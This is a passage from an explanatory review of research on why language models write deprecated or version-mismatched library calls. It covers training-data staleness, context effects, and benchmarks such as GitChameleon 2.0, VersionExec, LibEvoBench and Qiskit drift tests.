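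*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate over many calls. It uses programming tasks that a model can solve with either a current call or a deprecated one that still works. A lenient score counts every working solution, and a strict score counts only those without deprecated calls. The difference between the two scores is the share of tasks that the model solved with deprecated code.

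Of the models the researchers adapted for the purpose, the one with the best strict score solved 26.8% of the new-code tasks without deprecated calls and another 4.9% with them, so about 15% of its working solutions were deprecated. On tasks that moved existing code to another version, the strict score was 50.0% and the lenient score, which also counts solutions with deprecated calls, was 80.5%. About 38% of the working solutions were therefore deprecated. The paper describes this second result as strong control over deprecated usage, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 30 percentage points between the two scores.

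These shares are for specially adapted models and leave out code that failed, whereas Wang and colleagues never ran the completions. Cipollone and colleagues tested more recent general models, but they scored whether an answer suited the requested library version, not how often it contained a deprecated call.

### Code from coding agents

Studies of code that agents have contributed to real projects don't give a comparable rate either. The largest, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 302,579 commits that project histories record as AI-assisted, across 6,299 public repositories. The researchers ran code-checking tools on the files before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues, most commonly overly broad error handling, unused variables and undefined names. The paper doesn't list deprecated calls among the frequent problems and gives no count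 of them. They may have been rare, or the tools may not have recognized them.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them and added a new dependency in 1.3%. The study did not measure whether the library calls were current.

Two other studies count outdated packages. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) lists 364 new problems that agents introduced in 66 build files, the files that tell a computer how to assemble a program. Sixty of these problems, or 16%, were deprecated dependencies. Because this is a share of problems, it doesn't measure how many of the agents' dependencies were sound. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), 2.6% to 4.7% of the packages that four older models recommended were deprecated. These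 figures cover only Node.js, PHP and Perl, whose package registries mark deprecated packages.

There is better evidence on which library versions models choose. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve 1,000 Python tasks and name the version of each library. The versions they chose most often were released 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff. This is consistent with new releases spreading slowly through public code, but choosing an old version doesn't necessarily mean calling a deprecated API.

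*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents on 60 tasks that required a library but didn't name one, running each task three times. It counted a version as stale if the agent's declaration did not allow the newest release. The agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and the one using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

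These averages also depend on the mix of tasks. Both agents declared stale versions in all 30 runs with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic tests and has no command for fetching the newest version of a component. For instance, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when version 7 was out. Without these runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared a stale version in Python, mostly because both used an installation command that looks up the latest release.

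Sharma and colleagues did not count outdated calls in the agents' Python code, so that result does not show whether the code was current. An agent can install the newest release with a command and still write outdated calls from memory.

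## Why a model prefers the older call

The usual explanation is that public code contains more uses of the old call than of the new one, and training makes a model reproduce the proportions in its data. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) gives this explanation, without testing it, for the 204 warnings about deprecated calls in projects generated by Lovable, a tool that builds applications from written requests.

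Both premises are only partly true. The argument also leaves out the code around the call, which often matters more than the overall count.

### From counts to completions

Suppose `X = torch.` appears 100 times in the training data before a least-squares call. In 60 cases the next word is `lstsq`, the old call, and in 40 it is `linalg`, which leads to the new one. A model that minimizes its training loss gives `lstsq` a probability of 0.6 and `linalg` a probability of 0.4. The call it writes then depends on how the software picks a token.

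| Old calls in the training data | Completions with the old call, random draws | Completions with the old call, most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% |

When the older call is only modestly more probable than the newer one, a model that always picks the most probable token produces the older call every time. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the older call keeps appearing even after the newer one has become more common in the training data.

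A model also generates a call over several tokens, so software that always takes the most probable next token can produce the less probable call. The word `linalg` begins many calls, such as `torch.linalg.norm`, and gets probability from all of them. Suppose that after `torch.` the model gives `lstsq` a probability of 0.25 and `linalg` 0.35, with the rest divided among many other functions. After `linalg.`, it gives `lstsq` 0.4 and every other function less. The old call, `torch.lstsq`, then has a probability of 0.25, and the new one, `torch.linalg.lstsq`, has 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The software still produces the new call because it picks `linalg` first.

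### Old code does not always outnumber new code

In the sample that Wang and colleagues collected from public repositories, functions with a replacement call outnumbered functions with a deprecated one by about two to one. Deprecated calls were more common in only one of the eight libraries, Transformers, by 100 to 63. The counts were equal for pandas, at 69 each, and replacements were more than five times as common for NumPy. The general claim that deprecated calls are more common in public code is therefore false for this sample.

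Wang and colleagues' sample is biased toward new calls in two ways. They started with 247 pairs of old and new calls and dropped 102 because their search found no function using the old call or none using the new one. This excluded any replacement so recent that nobody had used it yet, the case in which old code dominates most. They also searched repositories as they stood in 2024. The oldest model they tested, CodeGen, dates from 2022, so some of the new calls they counted were probably written after it was trained.

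How long ago the change happened matters a great deal, because old calls can outnumber new ones for years. If every programmer switched to the replacement on the day the maintainers announced it, and nobody edited existing files, the new call would become as common as the old one only when the total number of uses had doubled. If public code that uses the function doubles every three years, that would take three years. Real programmers take time to switch, which makes the period longer. Wang and colleagues collected changes from releases since January 2019, so the earliest replacements had about five years to catch up.

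The first premise is therefore almost certain to hold for a recent change. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* points out that code for a new library feature is at first absent from the training data and then scarce. This fits Google's test of its new development kit, in which models mostly used the old kit.

### How closely models follow frequencies

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested 12 models on API calls that differ in how often they appear in public code. All the models did well on common calls but often got rare ones wrong, for example by inventing a call or misusing a real one. The replacement for a deprecated call is rare at first, so a model may get it wrong even when it chooses it.

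There is also evidence that how often an exact line appears in training data is a poor guide to what a model writes. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examines bugs instead of deprecated calls. It checks whether 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes appear in The Stack v2, an open collection of public code used to train several models. Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

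Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave models the code before each buggy line and sampled five completions. The models reproduced the buggy line much more often than the fix, even where only the fix was in the training data. If they simply reproduced what they had seen, they should have written more fixes than bugs. Having seen the bug in training raised the share of bugs considerably, while having seen the fix helped only slightly.

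The probabilities that the models gave the two lines followed exposure more closely. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the lines by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text's tokens higher probabilities on average.

| Version in the training data | Pairs in which StarCoder2 (7 billion weights) favored the fix |
|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% |
| Neither | 57% |
| Only the bug | 44% |

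Exposure shifted the preference, but by less than 20 percentage points between the extremes. The test recorded whether a line was present but not how many times, so it could have missed a stronger effect of repetition. The prompts also came from places where a programmer had made the mistake, and the bug may be the more natural continuation there because it resembles a lot of other code.

A model may also favor an old API call because it resembles other calls in the training data. A model that has seen thousands of lines with `torch.` followed by a short function name has learned a pattern that fits `torch.lstsq`, even if none of that code solves a least-squares problem. Counting only the uses of `torch.lstsq` would leave out this effect.

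Models may also favor the most common answer by more than its share of the training data. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' test of which library versions models choose, 75% of the answers for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, were version 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% of the answers were 1.24.3. The GitHub survey by Cipollone and colleagues found a much wider spread of version pins in real projects, but the two studies cover different sets of libraries, so the comparison is rough.

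### The surrounding code

Even accurate frequencies would not settle the choice, because a model predicts the next token from everything before it. If c stands for the surrounding code, the odds of the old call are

P(old | c) / P(new | c) = P(old) / P(new) × P(c | old) / P(c | new).

The first ratio on the right is the old call's overall count divided by the new call's. The second is how much more common this kind of surrounding code is next to the old call than next to the new one.

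For PyTorch, the sample split 42 to 58 between old and new calls. If the surrounding code appears ten times as often with the old call as with the new one, the odds become 420 to 58, and the old call has a probability of 88%. If it appears ten times as often with the new call, the odds are 42 to 580, and the probability falls to 7%. The factor of ten is invented, but the results are close to the rates that Wang and colleagues measured in outdated and up-to-date functions, so clues of moderate strength are enough to produce that gap.

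Wang and colleagues tested the effect directly on their six open models. For every prompt, they calculated how probable the model found each of the two calls, whichever one it went on to write. The score of a call is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities,

s(call) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the call).

They then compared the old and new scores with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain. For all six models, the old call scored significantly higher in outdated functions and the new call scored significantly higher in up-to-date functions, with p-values close to zero.

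This method favors shorter names, since each extra token multiplies the probability by at most 1. `torch.linalg.lstsq`, for example, has more tokens than `torch.lstsq`. But the bias is in the same direction for both kinds of function, so it can't explain why the preference reversed.

The test is better evidence for the influence of context than for the view Wang and colleagues use it to support, that models don't know which calls are deprecated. The models could give the new call a higher probability when the surrounding code suited it, and the test has no condition in which a model receives a deprecation notice. With thousands of prompts, even a small average difference gives a tiny p-value, so the p-values are a poor measure of the size of the effect.

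To identify possible clues, Wang and colleagues extracted the names of variables and called functions from the code around each call. For each pair of old and new calls, they divided the number of names found around both calls by the number found around either. If the old call appears near `A`, `B` and `solution`, and the new one near `A`, `B`, `residuals` and `rank`, the contexts share two of five names, for a similarity of 0.4. The average over all pairs was 0.266, so old and new calls tend to appear among different names.

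One weakness of the measure is that it depends on how many functions there are of each kind, because a larger set of functions contains more names. If the old functions contain 100 different names and the new ones 1,000, the similarity cannot exceed 0.1, even if every old name also appears in the new functions. Wang and colleagues also took names from the whole function, including lines after the call, which the model never saw.

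Their test probably understates the effect of context in one respect. The example prompt they print starts at the beginning of a function and omits the file's import lines. In an editor, a model would often see those lines, and `from torch.linalg import lstsq` leaves little doubt about which call the programmer wants.

### Replacements that resemble the original

If a model uses context to tell old calls from new ones, it should have the most trouble when both appear in the same context. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens when maintainers move a function to another package and change little else. For example, SciPy moved its function for counting combinations from `scipy.misc.comb` to `scipy.special.comb`. The code around the call looks the same before and after the move, so it doesn't indicate which name to use.

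For each library, they compared the similarity of old and new contexts with the deprecated usage rate. The last column below, which is not from their study, applies CodeLlama's average behavior to each library's mix of outdated and up-to-date functions.

| Library | Context similarity | Deprecated usage rate across models | Rate expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.672 | 40% to 100% | 56% |
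| pandas | 0.193 | 30% to 80% | 47% |
| PyTorch | 0.126 | 50% to 70% | 42% |
| SciPy | 0.094 | 30% to 50% | 22% |
| TensorFlow | 0.078 | below 25% | 28% |
| scikit-learn | 0.060 | below 20% | 44% |
| NumPy | 0.056 | below 20% | 23% |
| seaborn | 0.054 | 20% to 60% | 40% |

The rate of deprecated calls generally rises with similarity, as Wang and colleagues say, but seaborn is an exception. It has the lowest similarity, yet some models used the deprecated call in up to 60% of the completions that counted. Its mix of functions is enough to explain this, since about 40% of the seaborn functions were outdated and a model with average behavior would have a rate of 40%.

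The mix of outdated and up-to-date functions does not explain the results for scikit-learn or SciPy. Almost half of the scikit-learn functions were outdated, but every model used deprecated calls less than 20% of the time. The models used them 30% to 50% of the time for SciPy, where only one function in seven was outdated. PyTorch's rate was also higher than expected. Contexts are more similar in PyTorch and SciPy than in scikit-learn, which supports the argument about package moves.

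The evidence is still limited. It covers only eight libraries, and Transformers, which has by far the highest similarity at 0.672, had fewer than six functions per pair, so a few copied files could produce that figure. Transformers also raises the overall average to 0.266, since the other seven libraries are all below 0.2. NumPy, SciPy and TensorFlow have far more new functions than old ones, which lowers their similarity for the reason given above.

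A better test would compare individual pairs of old and new calls by how much the call changed. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) now provides data for such a test. It covers 830 pairs from 33 libraries and records where each replacement is located and how its parameters differ. Replacements for methods, which are functions attached to an object, usually stay closer to the original's location than replacements for classes do. Parameters vary most among ordinary functions. If Wang and colleagues are right, models should confuse old and new methods more often than old and new functions with very different parameters, but nobody seems to have tested this.

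### Training data older than the cutoff

A model with a recent knowledge cutoff may have been trained mostly on older data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this for Wikipedia, which keeps past versions of its articles. They collected 5,000 of the most edited articles as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each version's perplexity for several open models. The month with the lowest perplexity is a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because those versions best match what the model learned.

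For some models, the effective cutoff matched the date of their training data. Pythia trained on a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and its perplexity was lowest on versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where even a recent collection contains many old pages and copies of Wikipedia from other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often failed to catch slightly different versions of the same article. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies elsewhere still gave the model an effective cutoff of around January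 2020.

Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's developers deliberately included the 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because the old web copies then made up a larger share of the training data.

Code has the same problem. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) traced files from The Stack v2 through the history of almost all public repositories. In a random sample of one in 128 of the collection's approximately 583 million files, 17.3% had a newer version. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before the collection's September 2023 cutoff. In a smaller edition with most duplicates removed, 10.2% of files had a newer version.

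One reason is that programmers copy whole projects. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked for known bug fixes in The Stack v2 and found code that was no longer in the original project at the cutoff. It attributes this to clones and forks, copies of a repository that may never receive later changes. If a project replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021, forks made in 2020 and never updated still contain the old call.

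These figures do not measure how many calls are outdated. A newer version of a file may use the same calls as the old one, and a file with no newer version may contain many deprecated ones. The second case could well be more important, since 58% of the files had never changed after their first upload and so kept the calls that were current when they were written.

StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, an open collection of code, but nobody appears to have published a count of the old and new calls in it. With such a count, researchers could compare how often StarCoder2 uses each call with how often the call appears in its training data, instead of relying on a code search from a later year.

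Recent models still show signs of old data. In a test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the median library version for GPT-5.4 was about 16 months older than the model's published cutoff of August 2025. The longest lag, 31 months for Qwen3.5, is less certain because the researchers found no official cutoff for that model or five others and asked the models instead, which is not a reliable method. Six models also named a NumPy version released after their supposed cutoff. The researchers think these models guessed the next version number, but some of the cutoffs may be wrong.

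Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5 and two Qwen3 models came out between July 2025 and February 2026, but their median library versions all dated from March to July 2023. Qwen3.5 came out seven months after the Qwen3 models, but its median version was only one to three months newer than theirs.

### Code written by models

Models now write a good part of the code that later models will learn from, so their use of old calls might lead later models to use them too. This can happen only if models write a large share of public code, they use old calls more often than programmers do, and the code containing those calls ends up in later training data.

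There is good evidence that AI writes a large share of new code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions written by people from those written by models. Given one of each, it rated the model's function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. They then applied it to the work of 170,000 developers on GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports the resulting estimate that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024. The share has presumably grown since.

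In a study of AI-assisted commits, Liu and colleagues followed 464,900 problems from the commits that introduced them to the latest version of each project, and found that 22.7% were still there. The figure was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old, so older problems were about as likely to remain. These figures cover code problems in general, not deprecated calls in particular. The same commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added (439,817 against 432,748), so model-written changes can also clean up old code.

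A simple calculation suggests how much feedback could matter. If models write a share a of new code and use the old call with frequency m, while people use it with frequency h, then the share of old calls in new code is

a × m + (1 − a) × h.

Suppose 42% of existing code uses the old call, models use it at the same rate, and people use it in only 10% of the new code they write. If models write 30% of new code, the share of new code that uses the old call is 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. If they write 90%, it is about 39%. Both figures are below 42%, so the old call still becomes rarer, but very slowly in the second case. When most existing code uses the old call, models that favor the more common call even more strongly than existing code does would slow the decline further.

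The effect reverses if models use the new call more often than people do. That could happen if developers train their models on recent code or if coding agents look up current documentation. No study seems to have measured both rates for the same calls, so even the direction of the feedback is unknown.

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) examined a related question and found that AI assistants perform better with programming languages and frameworks that are already popular, which could make those still more popular. The paper does not determine how much of their advantage comes from AI and how much existed before.

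## Whether a model can write for a named library version

One simple remedy for outdated calls is telling the model which library version the code is for. A user can add "for PyTorch 1.7" to a request, and a coding tool can copy `torch==1.7.0` from the project's dependency file into the prompt. Researchers call this task version-conditioned generation. The prompt names a version, and the code has to run on it.

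The right call for a named version may be older or newer than the one the model would write by default. Code for PyTorch 1.7, for example, still needs `torch.lstsq`. The model has to know both the old and the new call, and also which releases contain each one.

Most benchmarks name the library version in every prompt, so they measure how often models succeed at the task but not whether naming the version helped. Measuring that requires running the same prompts without the version and comparing the results.

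### Early benchmarks

The VersiCode benchmark (Wu and colleagues, 2024) covered 300 libraries and 2,207 versions. In their study of which library versions models choose, Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored more than 50 points lower on VersiCode than on standard programming benchmarks. That gap overstates the effect of versions, because the tasks also differ in other ways. VersiCode also compared the model's text with an expected answer instead of running the code.

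The first GitChameleon (Islah and colleagues, 2024) ran the code that models wrote for 116 Python problems, each tied to one library version. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them when given ten attempts at each. LibEvolutionEval (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested code completion across library versions and found lower accuracy for recent releases, which had little code in the training data. Cipollone and colleagues object that most of its questions concern calls that never changed, so a model can answer them without knowing about versions.

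### GitChameleon 2.0

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) expanded the earlier set to 328 problems from 26 Python libraries, which took more than 350 hours of manual work. Each problem is based on a documented breaking change. The model receives an instruction, the start of a function and the required version, and hidden tests then run its code on exactly that version. The releases date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models' training data probably covered them, and a knowledge cutoff usually doesn't explain a failure.

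One problem is to draw a violin plot, a chart of how values are distributed, with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw` and failed the test, because version 0.13.0 uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. Misra and colleagues describe `bw` as deprecated, so the code may well have drawn the right chart. At least some of the tests therefore count deprecated usage as failure.

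The best models solved about half of the problems on their own. They did better when given documentation or an error message from a test.

| Model | On its own | With retrieved documentation | After seeing a test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

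For the documentation column, a search program picked three documents from a collection of 536. It found only about half of the relevant ones, so perfect retrieval would probably have given a larger gain than 6 to 10 points.

The last column shows results with self-debugging. When a model's first answer failed, it received the error from a separate, visible test and tried again. For the models tested this way, the success rate on the hidden tests rose by 11 to 34 percentage points. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models on the first attempt, went from 33.8% to 67.7%.

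Part of this gain may come from the wording of the tests. The error message in the seaborn example names the two parameters to use, and a visible test with a message like that shows the model the answer. The models also improved more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. With self-debugging, GPT-4.1 went from about 49% on both to 77% on the visible tests and 63% on the hidden ones.

Asking models to reason step by step raised the score of one Llama 3.1 model from 30.2% to 36.6% but lowered that of GPT-4.1 mini from 44.2% to 24.1%. Misra and colleagues also tried to improve the wording of the prompts automatically, but this made no significant difference.

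The agents did not do much better than the models alone. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems when it answered directly, but between 23.9% and 33.5%, depending on the search service, when it had a web search tool and no way to run code. Adding a sandbox, a protected environment where the agent could run its code with the right library versions, raised the best of these results to 50.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 55.3% with a sandbox and DuckDuckGo search.

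Commercial coding assistants had access to the internet and a terminal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 48.8% of the problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model scored without tools. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents are much more capable. Still, the results show that an agent with a search tool and a terminal won't necessarily use them to check a version.

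Models did best when a function's behavior had changed and worst when the problem needed a newly added feature, where success without self-debugging ranged from 25% to 50%. New features also have the fewest existing code examples.

Every prompt in GitChameleon 2.0 included the version number, so the results don't show how much the number helped. A model that made no use of it would still solve any problem where the call it usually writes works in that version.

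### Running the same tasks with and without a version

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that contained only the task with prompts that also named the library and version. Its benchmark, VersionExec, has 316 Python tasks that use external libraries. The study ran the models' code in two environments, one with older versions of the libraries and one with newer versions. The table gives the share of answers that passed all tests.

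| Model | Older versions, not named | Older versions, named | Newer versions, not named | Newer versions, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7% | 26.5% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 36.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 41.4% | 44.3% |

Naming the version raised the score by 2 to 4 points for older versions and changed it by −1 to 3 points for newer ones. One point is about three tasks, and Le-Anh and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

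When the prompt included the library version, type errors fell from 85 to 68. Python often raises a type error when code passes a parameter that the function does not accept, a mistake one would expect in a call written for another release. But more than half of all failures came from code that ran and gave a result the tests rejected. A version number does little to correct faulty logic, and these failures rose slightly, from 413 to 421.

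The models also scored about 10 points lower on the older versions than on the newer ones when the prompt didn't name a version. The tasks were the same, so the models' default code was evidently often too new for the older versions. Naming the older version in the prompt recovered only 2 to 4 of those points.

### LibEvoBench: three tasks and four prompts

LibEvoBench, from Cipollone and colleagues, covers far more calls but does not run any code. It has roughly 124,000 questions about 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and a program checks the answers against the researchers' record of each release.

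The benchmark has three tasks:

- **API Calling** takes real code from a public project with a pinned library version, removes a call and asks the model to fill the gap.
- **API Identification** gives a version, a module and a description, and asks for the function's name. One question describes an inverse fast Hankel transform in SciPy 1.7 and asks the model to complete `scipy.fft.___`. The answer is `ifht`.
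- **Signature Recall** gives a function's full name and a version, and asks for its complete list of parameters.

API Calling is the only task that compares prompts with and without a version. It has four levels.

| Level | What the model sees | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the code around the gap | the function |
| L1 | the code and a description of the function, with its name removed | the function |
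| L2 | the same, plus a comment such as `# requires: torch==2.2` | the function |
| L3 | the code, the function's name and the version | the arguments |

Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for every model from L0 to L1, but did not measurably improve from L1 to L2, which adds only the version.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that documentation helps a great deal and version numbers do not. The finding about documentation needs care because the "documentation" at L1 describes the very function that the model is supposed to name. Several calls could often make sense in a passage of code, and the description shows which one the original programmer wanted. A developer's tool would have to work out the right function before it could supply such a description.

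The description also contains nothing about versions. The researchers kept only the opening text, up to 600 characters, and deleted the function's parameters and any phrase that revealed a release. The gain therefore shows that models can find a function from a description of what it does, not that documentation helps them choose between releases.

Another part of the reason that naming the version brought no gain is that it cannot matter for functions that never changed, which outnumber the others in API Calling by about five to one. A fairer comparison uses only functions that changed. For those in PyTorch, naming the version changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +2.1 points across twelve models. Accuracy rose for eight of them, including GPT-5.4, which went from 85.3% to 86.4%. The margins of error are around 2 to 4 points, so no single model clearly improved.

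Even in this comparison, naming the version is unlikely to help much, because the code around the gap comes from a project that used the right version and already contains clues to the right call. The prompt can also contain part of the name. In the printed example, the code stops after `torch.` and the model only has to add `compile`. If the code stopped after `torch.linalg.`, it would already rule out `torch.lstsq`.

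The result also doesn't apply to parameters. L3 and Signature Recall always name the version, so nobody knows how much worse the models would have done without it. This is a serious gap in the evidence because changed parameters are a large part of API evolution.

### Stable and evolving APIs

Cipollone and colleagues call an API stable if it exists with the same parameters in every release they covered, and evolving if maintainers added it, removed it or changed its parameters. Models did better on stable APIs, and their accuracy there was about the same whichever release the question named. On evolving APIs, accuracy fell toward the newest releases.

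To rank models, the researchers defined the Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS. For each version v, let S be the model's score on stable APIs and E its score on evolving ones. The two are combined as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

B(v) = 2 × S(v) × E(v) / (S(v) + E(v)).

The final score subtracts two penalties and averages the result over every combination of library and task:

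SEUS = average of [mean of B(v) − 0.5 × standard deviation of E(v) − 0.5 × A].

The standard deviation is large when a model performs much better on some releases than on others. A is the share of the model's answers on evolving APIs that are anachronistic, meaning from the wrong release.

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
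| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |

GPT-5.4's two scores have a harmonic mean of 89.1. Penalties of 2.0 points for unevenness and 1.0 for anachronistic answers lower this to about 86. GPT-5.5 ranks below it mainly because its results varied more between releases. The weights of 0.5 are arbitrary, but the ranking barely changed when the researchers tried others.

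A model could do worse on evolving APIs than on stable ones simply because it has seen fewer examples of them. A stable function has existed throughout the period, so programmers have had years to write code with it, while an evolving one may have appeared only in the last few releases. The gap between the two groups therefore does not measure only confusion about versions.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. When GPT-5.4 filled in a missing PyTorch function, it scored 87.2% on stable functions and 85.3% on evolving ones. When it listed the parameters of SciPy functions, it scored 98.0% and 81.2%, respectively. Programmers rarely need a function's complete list of parameters, so the first result is closer to everyday work.

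### What the errors look like

LibEvoBench classifies wrong functions as anachronistic, unknown or invalid. If the right answer is `np.trapezoid` in NumPy 2.4, then `np.trapz` is anachronistic because it was removed, `np.trapezium` is unknown because it never existed, and `np.sum` is invalid because it exists in that version but is not the right function.

For every model and library, fewer than 3% of the answers on evolving functions were anachronistic. But the anachronistic class leaves out most deprecated usage, because a deprecated function that is still in the release and its documentation counts as invalid. Some invalid answers may also be good code, since nobody ran them. Cipollone and colleagues add that, when uncertain, models tend to use common functions that exist in nearly every release.

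Anachronistic parameters, such as `interpolation` in a call to `np.percentile` on NumPy 2.4, are more common. In Signature Recall, Cipollone and colleagues put their usual share at 6% to 14%. The strongest models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, had lower rates of about 4% to 7%, depending on the library.

Models make this mistake less often when they write an actual call. At L3, where they filled in only the arguments that the code seemed to need, between 0.6% and 2.6% of the parameters were anachronistic. A model that has to list every parameter must also decide on the rarely used ones, which a normal call leaves out. The L3 range is therefore the better guide to how often a programmer would meet the problem, at least for functions whose parameters have changed.

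### Cutoffs and reasoning

Cipollone and colleagues compared each release date with each model's published knowledge cutoff to check whether results declined toward newer releases because those releases came out after the models' training data ended. Results on evolving APIs still declined for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every release in the benchmark.

For models with earlier cutoffs, accuracy on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, so the cutoff explains only part of the decline. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the rest to how much code used each release by the time of training, which fits the slow spread of new calls through public repositories.

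The main results come from models that answered immediately. The researchers repeated the PyTorch questions with three models that could reason before answering. All three became more accurate, but the decline remained. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between stable and evolving APIs grew from 7.5 points in the oldest release to 24.8 in the newest. With reasoning, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7.

Reasoning did make the version number slightly more useful. The table shows how much naming the version raised accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions.

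| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 points | 1.7 points |

Cipollone and colleagues reasonably call these gains marginal. But the gains are about the same size as those in VersionExec, so the phrase "no benefit" in the paper's summary is slightly too strong.

In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 could search the web while answering 16,444 PyTorch questions that each named a version, but it never did. The instruction to output only the missing code may have discouraged searching. Even without that instruction, a model that is confident about a familiar call might not look it up.

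### Asking for one version and running on another

Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, had models write whole functions and ran the generated code. The functions used Qiskit, a quantum programming library that changed substantially across versions 0.43 (2023), 1.3 (November 2024) and 2.0 (March 2025).

Rasyidi and Faiz gave each of 17 models 50 tasks for three versions of Qiskit, with prompts that began by naming the version, as in "Using Qiskit v1.3". Each model wrote three answers per task and version, or 450 programs in total. They ran every program on all three versions and put the results in a matrix, with a row for each version requested and a column for each version used to run the code.

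The diagonal of the matrix shows how often code worked on the version the prompt asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 72.0% of the time on version 0.43, 43.3% on 1.3 and 85.3% on 2.0. Nearly all the models had a similar dip on 1.3, where Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 51.3%, and Llama 4 Scout lowest, at 2.0%.

The tests checked that a program ran and returned the right kind of value, but often didn't check whether it built the correct quantum circuit. The scores therefore measure whether the API calls worked more than whether the programs were correct.

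When the prompt asked for Qiskit 1.3 code, GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote programs that passed 25% of the time on version 1.3 and 69% of the time on version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz take this as a sign that the model tends to write recent Qiskit code even when the user wants an older version.

When the prompt asked for version 0.43, GPT-5.4's programs passed 67% of the time on that version and 66% on 2.0. Success on 2.0 does not prove that the code was too modern, which would be the opposite of the usual complaint about outdated calls. Many of the programs presumably used calls that work in both versions.

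### The low scores on version 1.3

Rasyidi and Faiz's scoring method may account for much of the dip. They sorted each run into a pass, a "soft fail" that worked but printed a deprecation warning, or a "hard fail" that stopped with an error, and counted only passes toward the scores. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published rates work out to 865 passes in 1,350 runs. The other 485 runs match the paper's count of failures, and 284 of them were soft fails. Counting soft fails as passes would raise the model's overall success rate from 64% to 85%.

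Another benchmark shows how much scores can depend on whether deprecated calls are accepted. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, a small Llama 3.1 model without any special adaptation solved 30.5% of one set of tasks when they were accepted and 22.0% when they were not. When it moved existing code to another version, it scored 64.6% and 42.7%, respectively.

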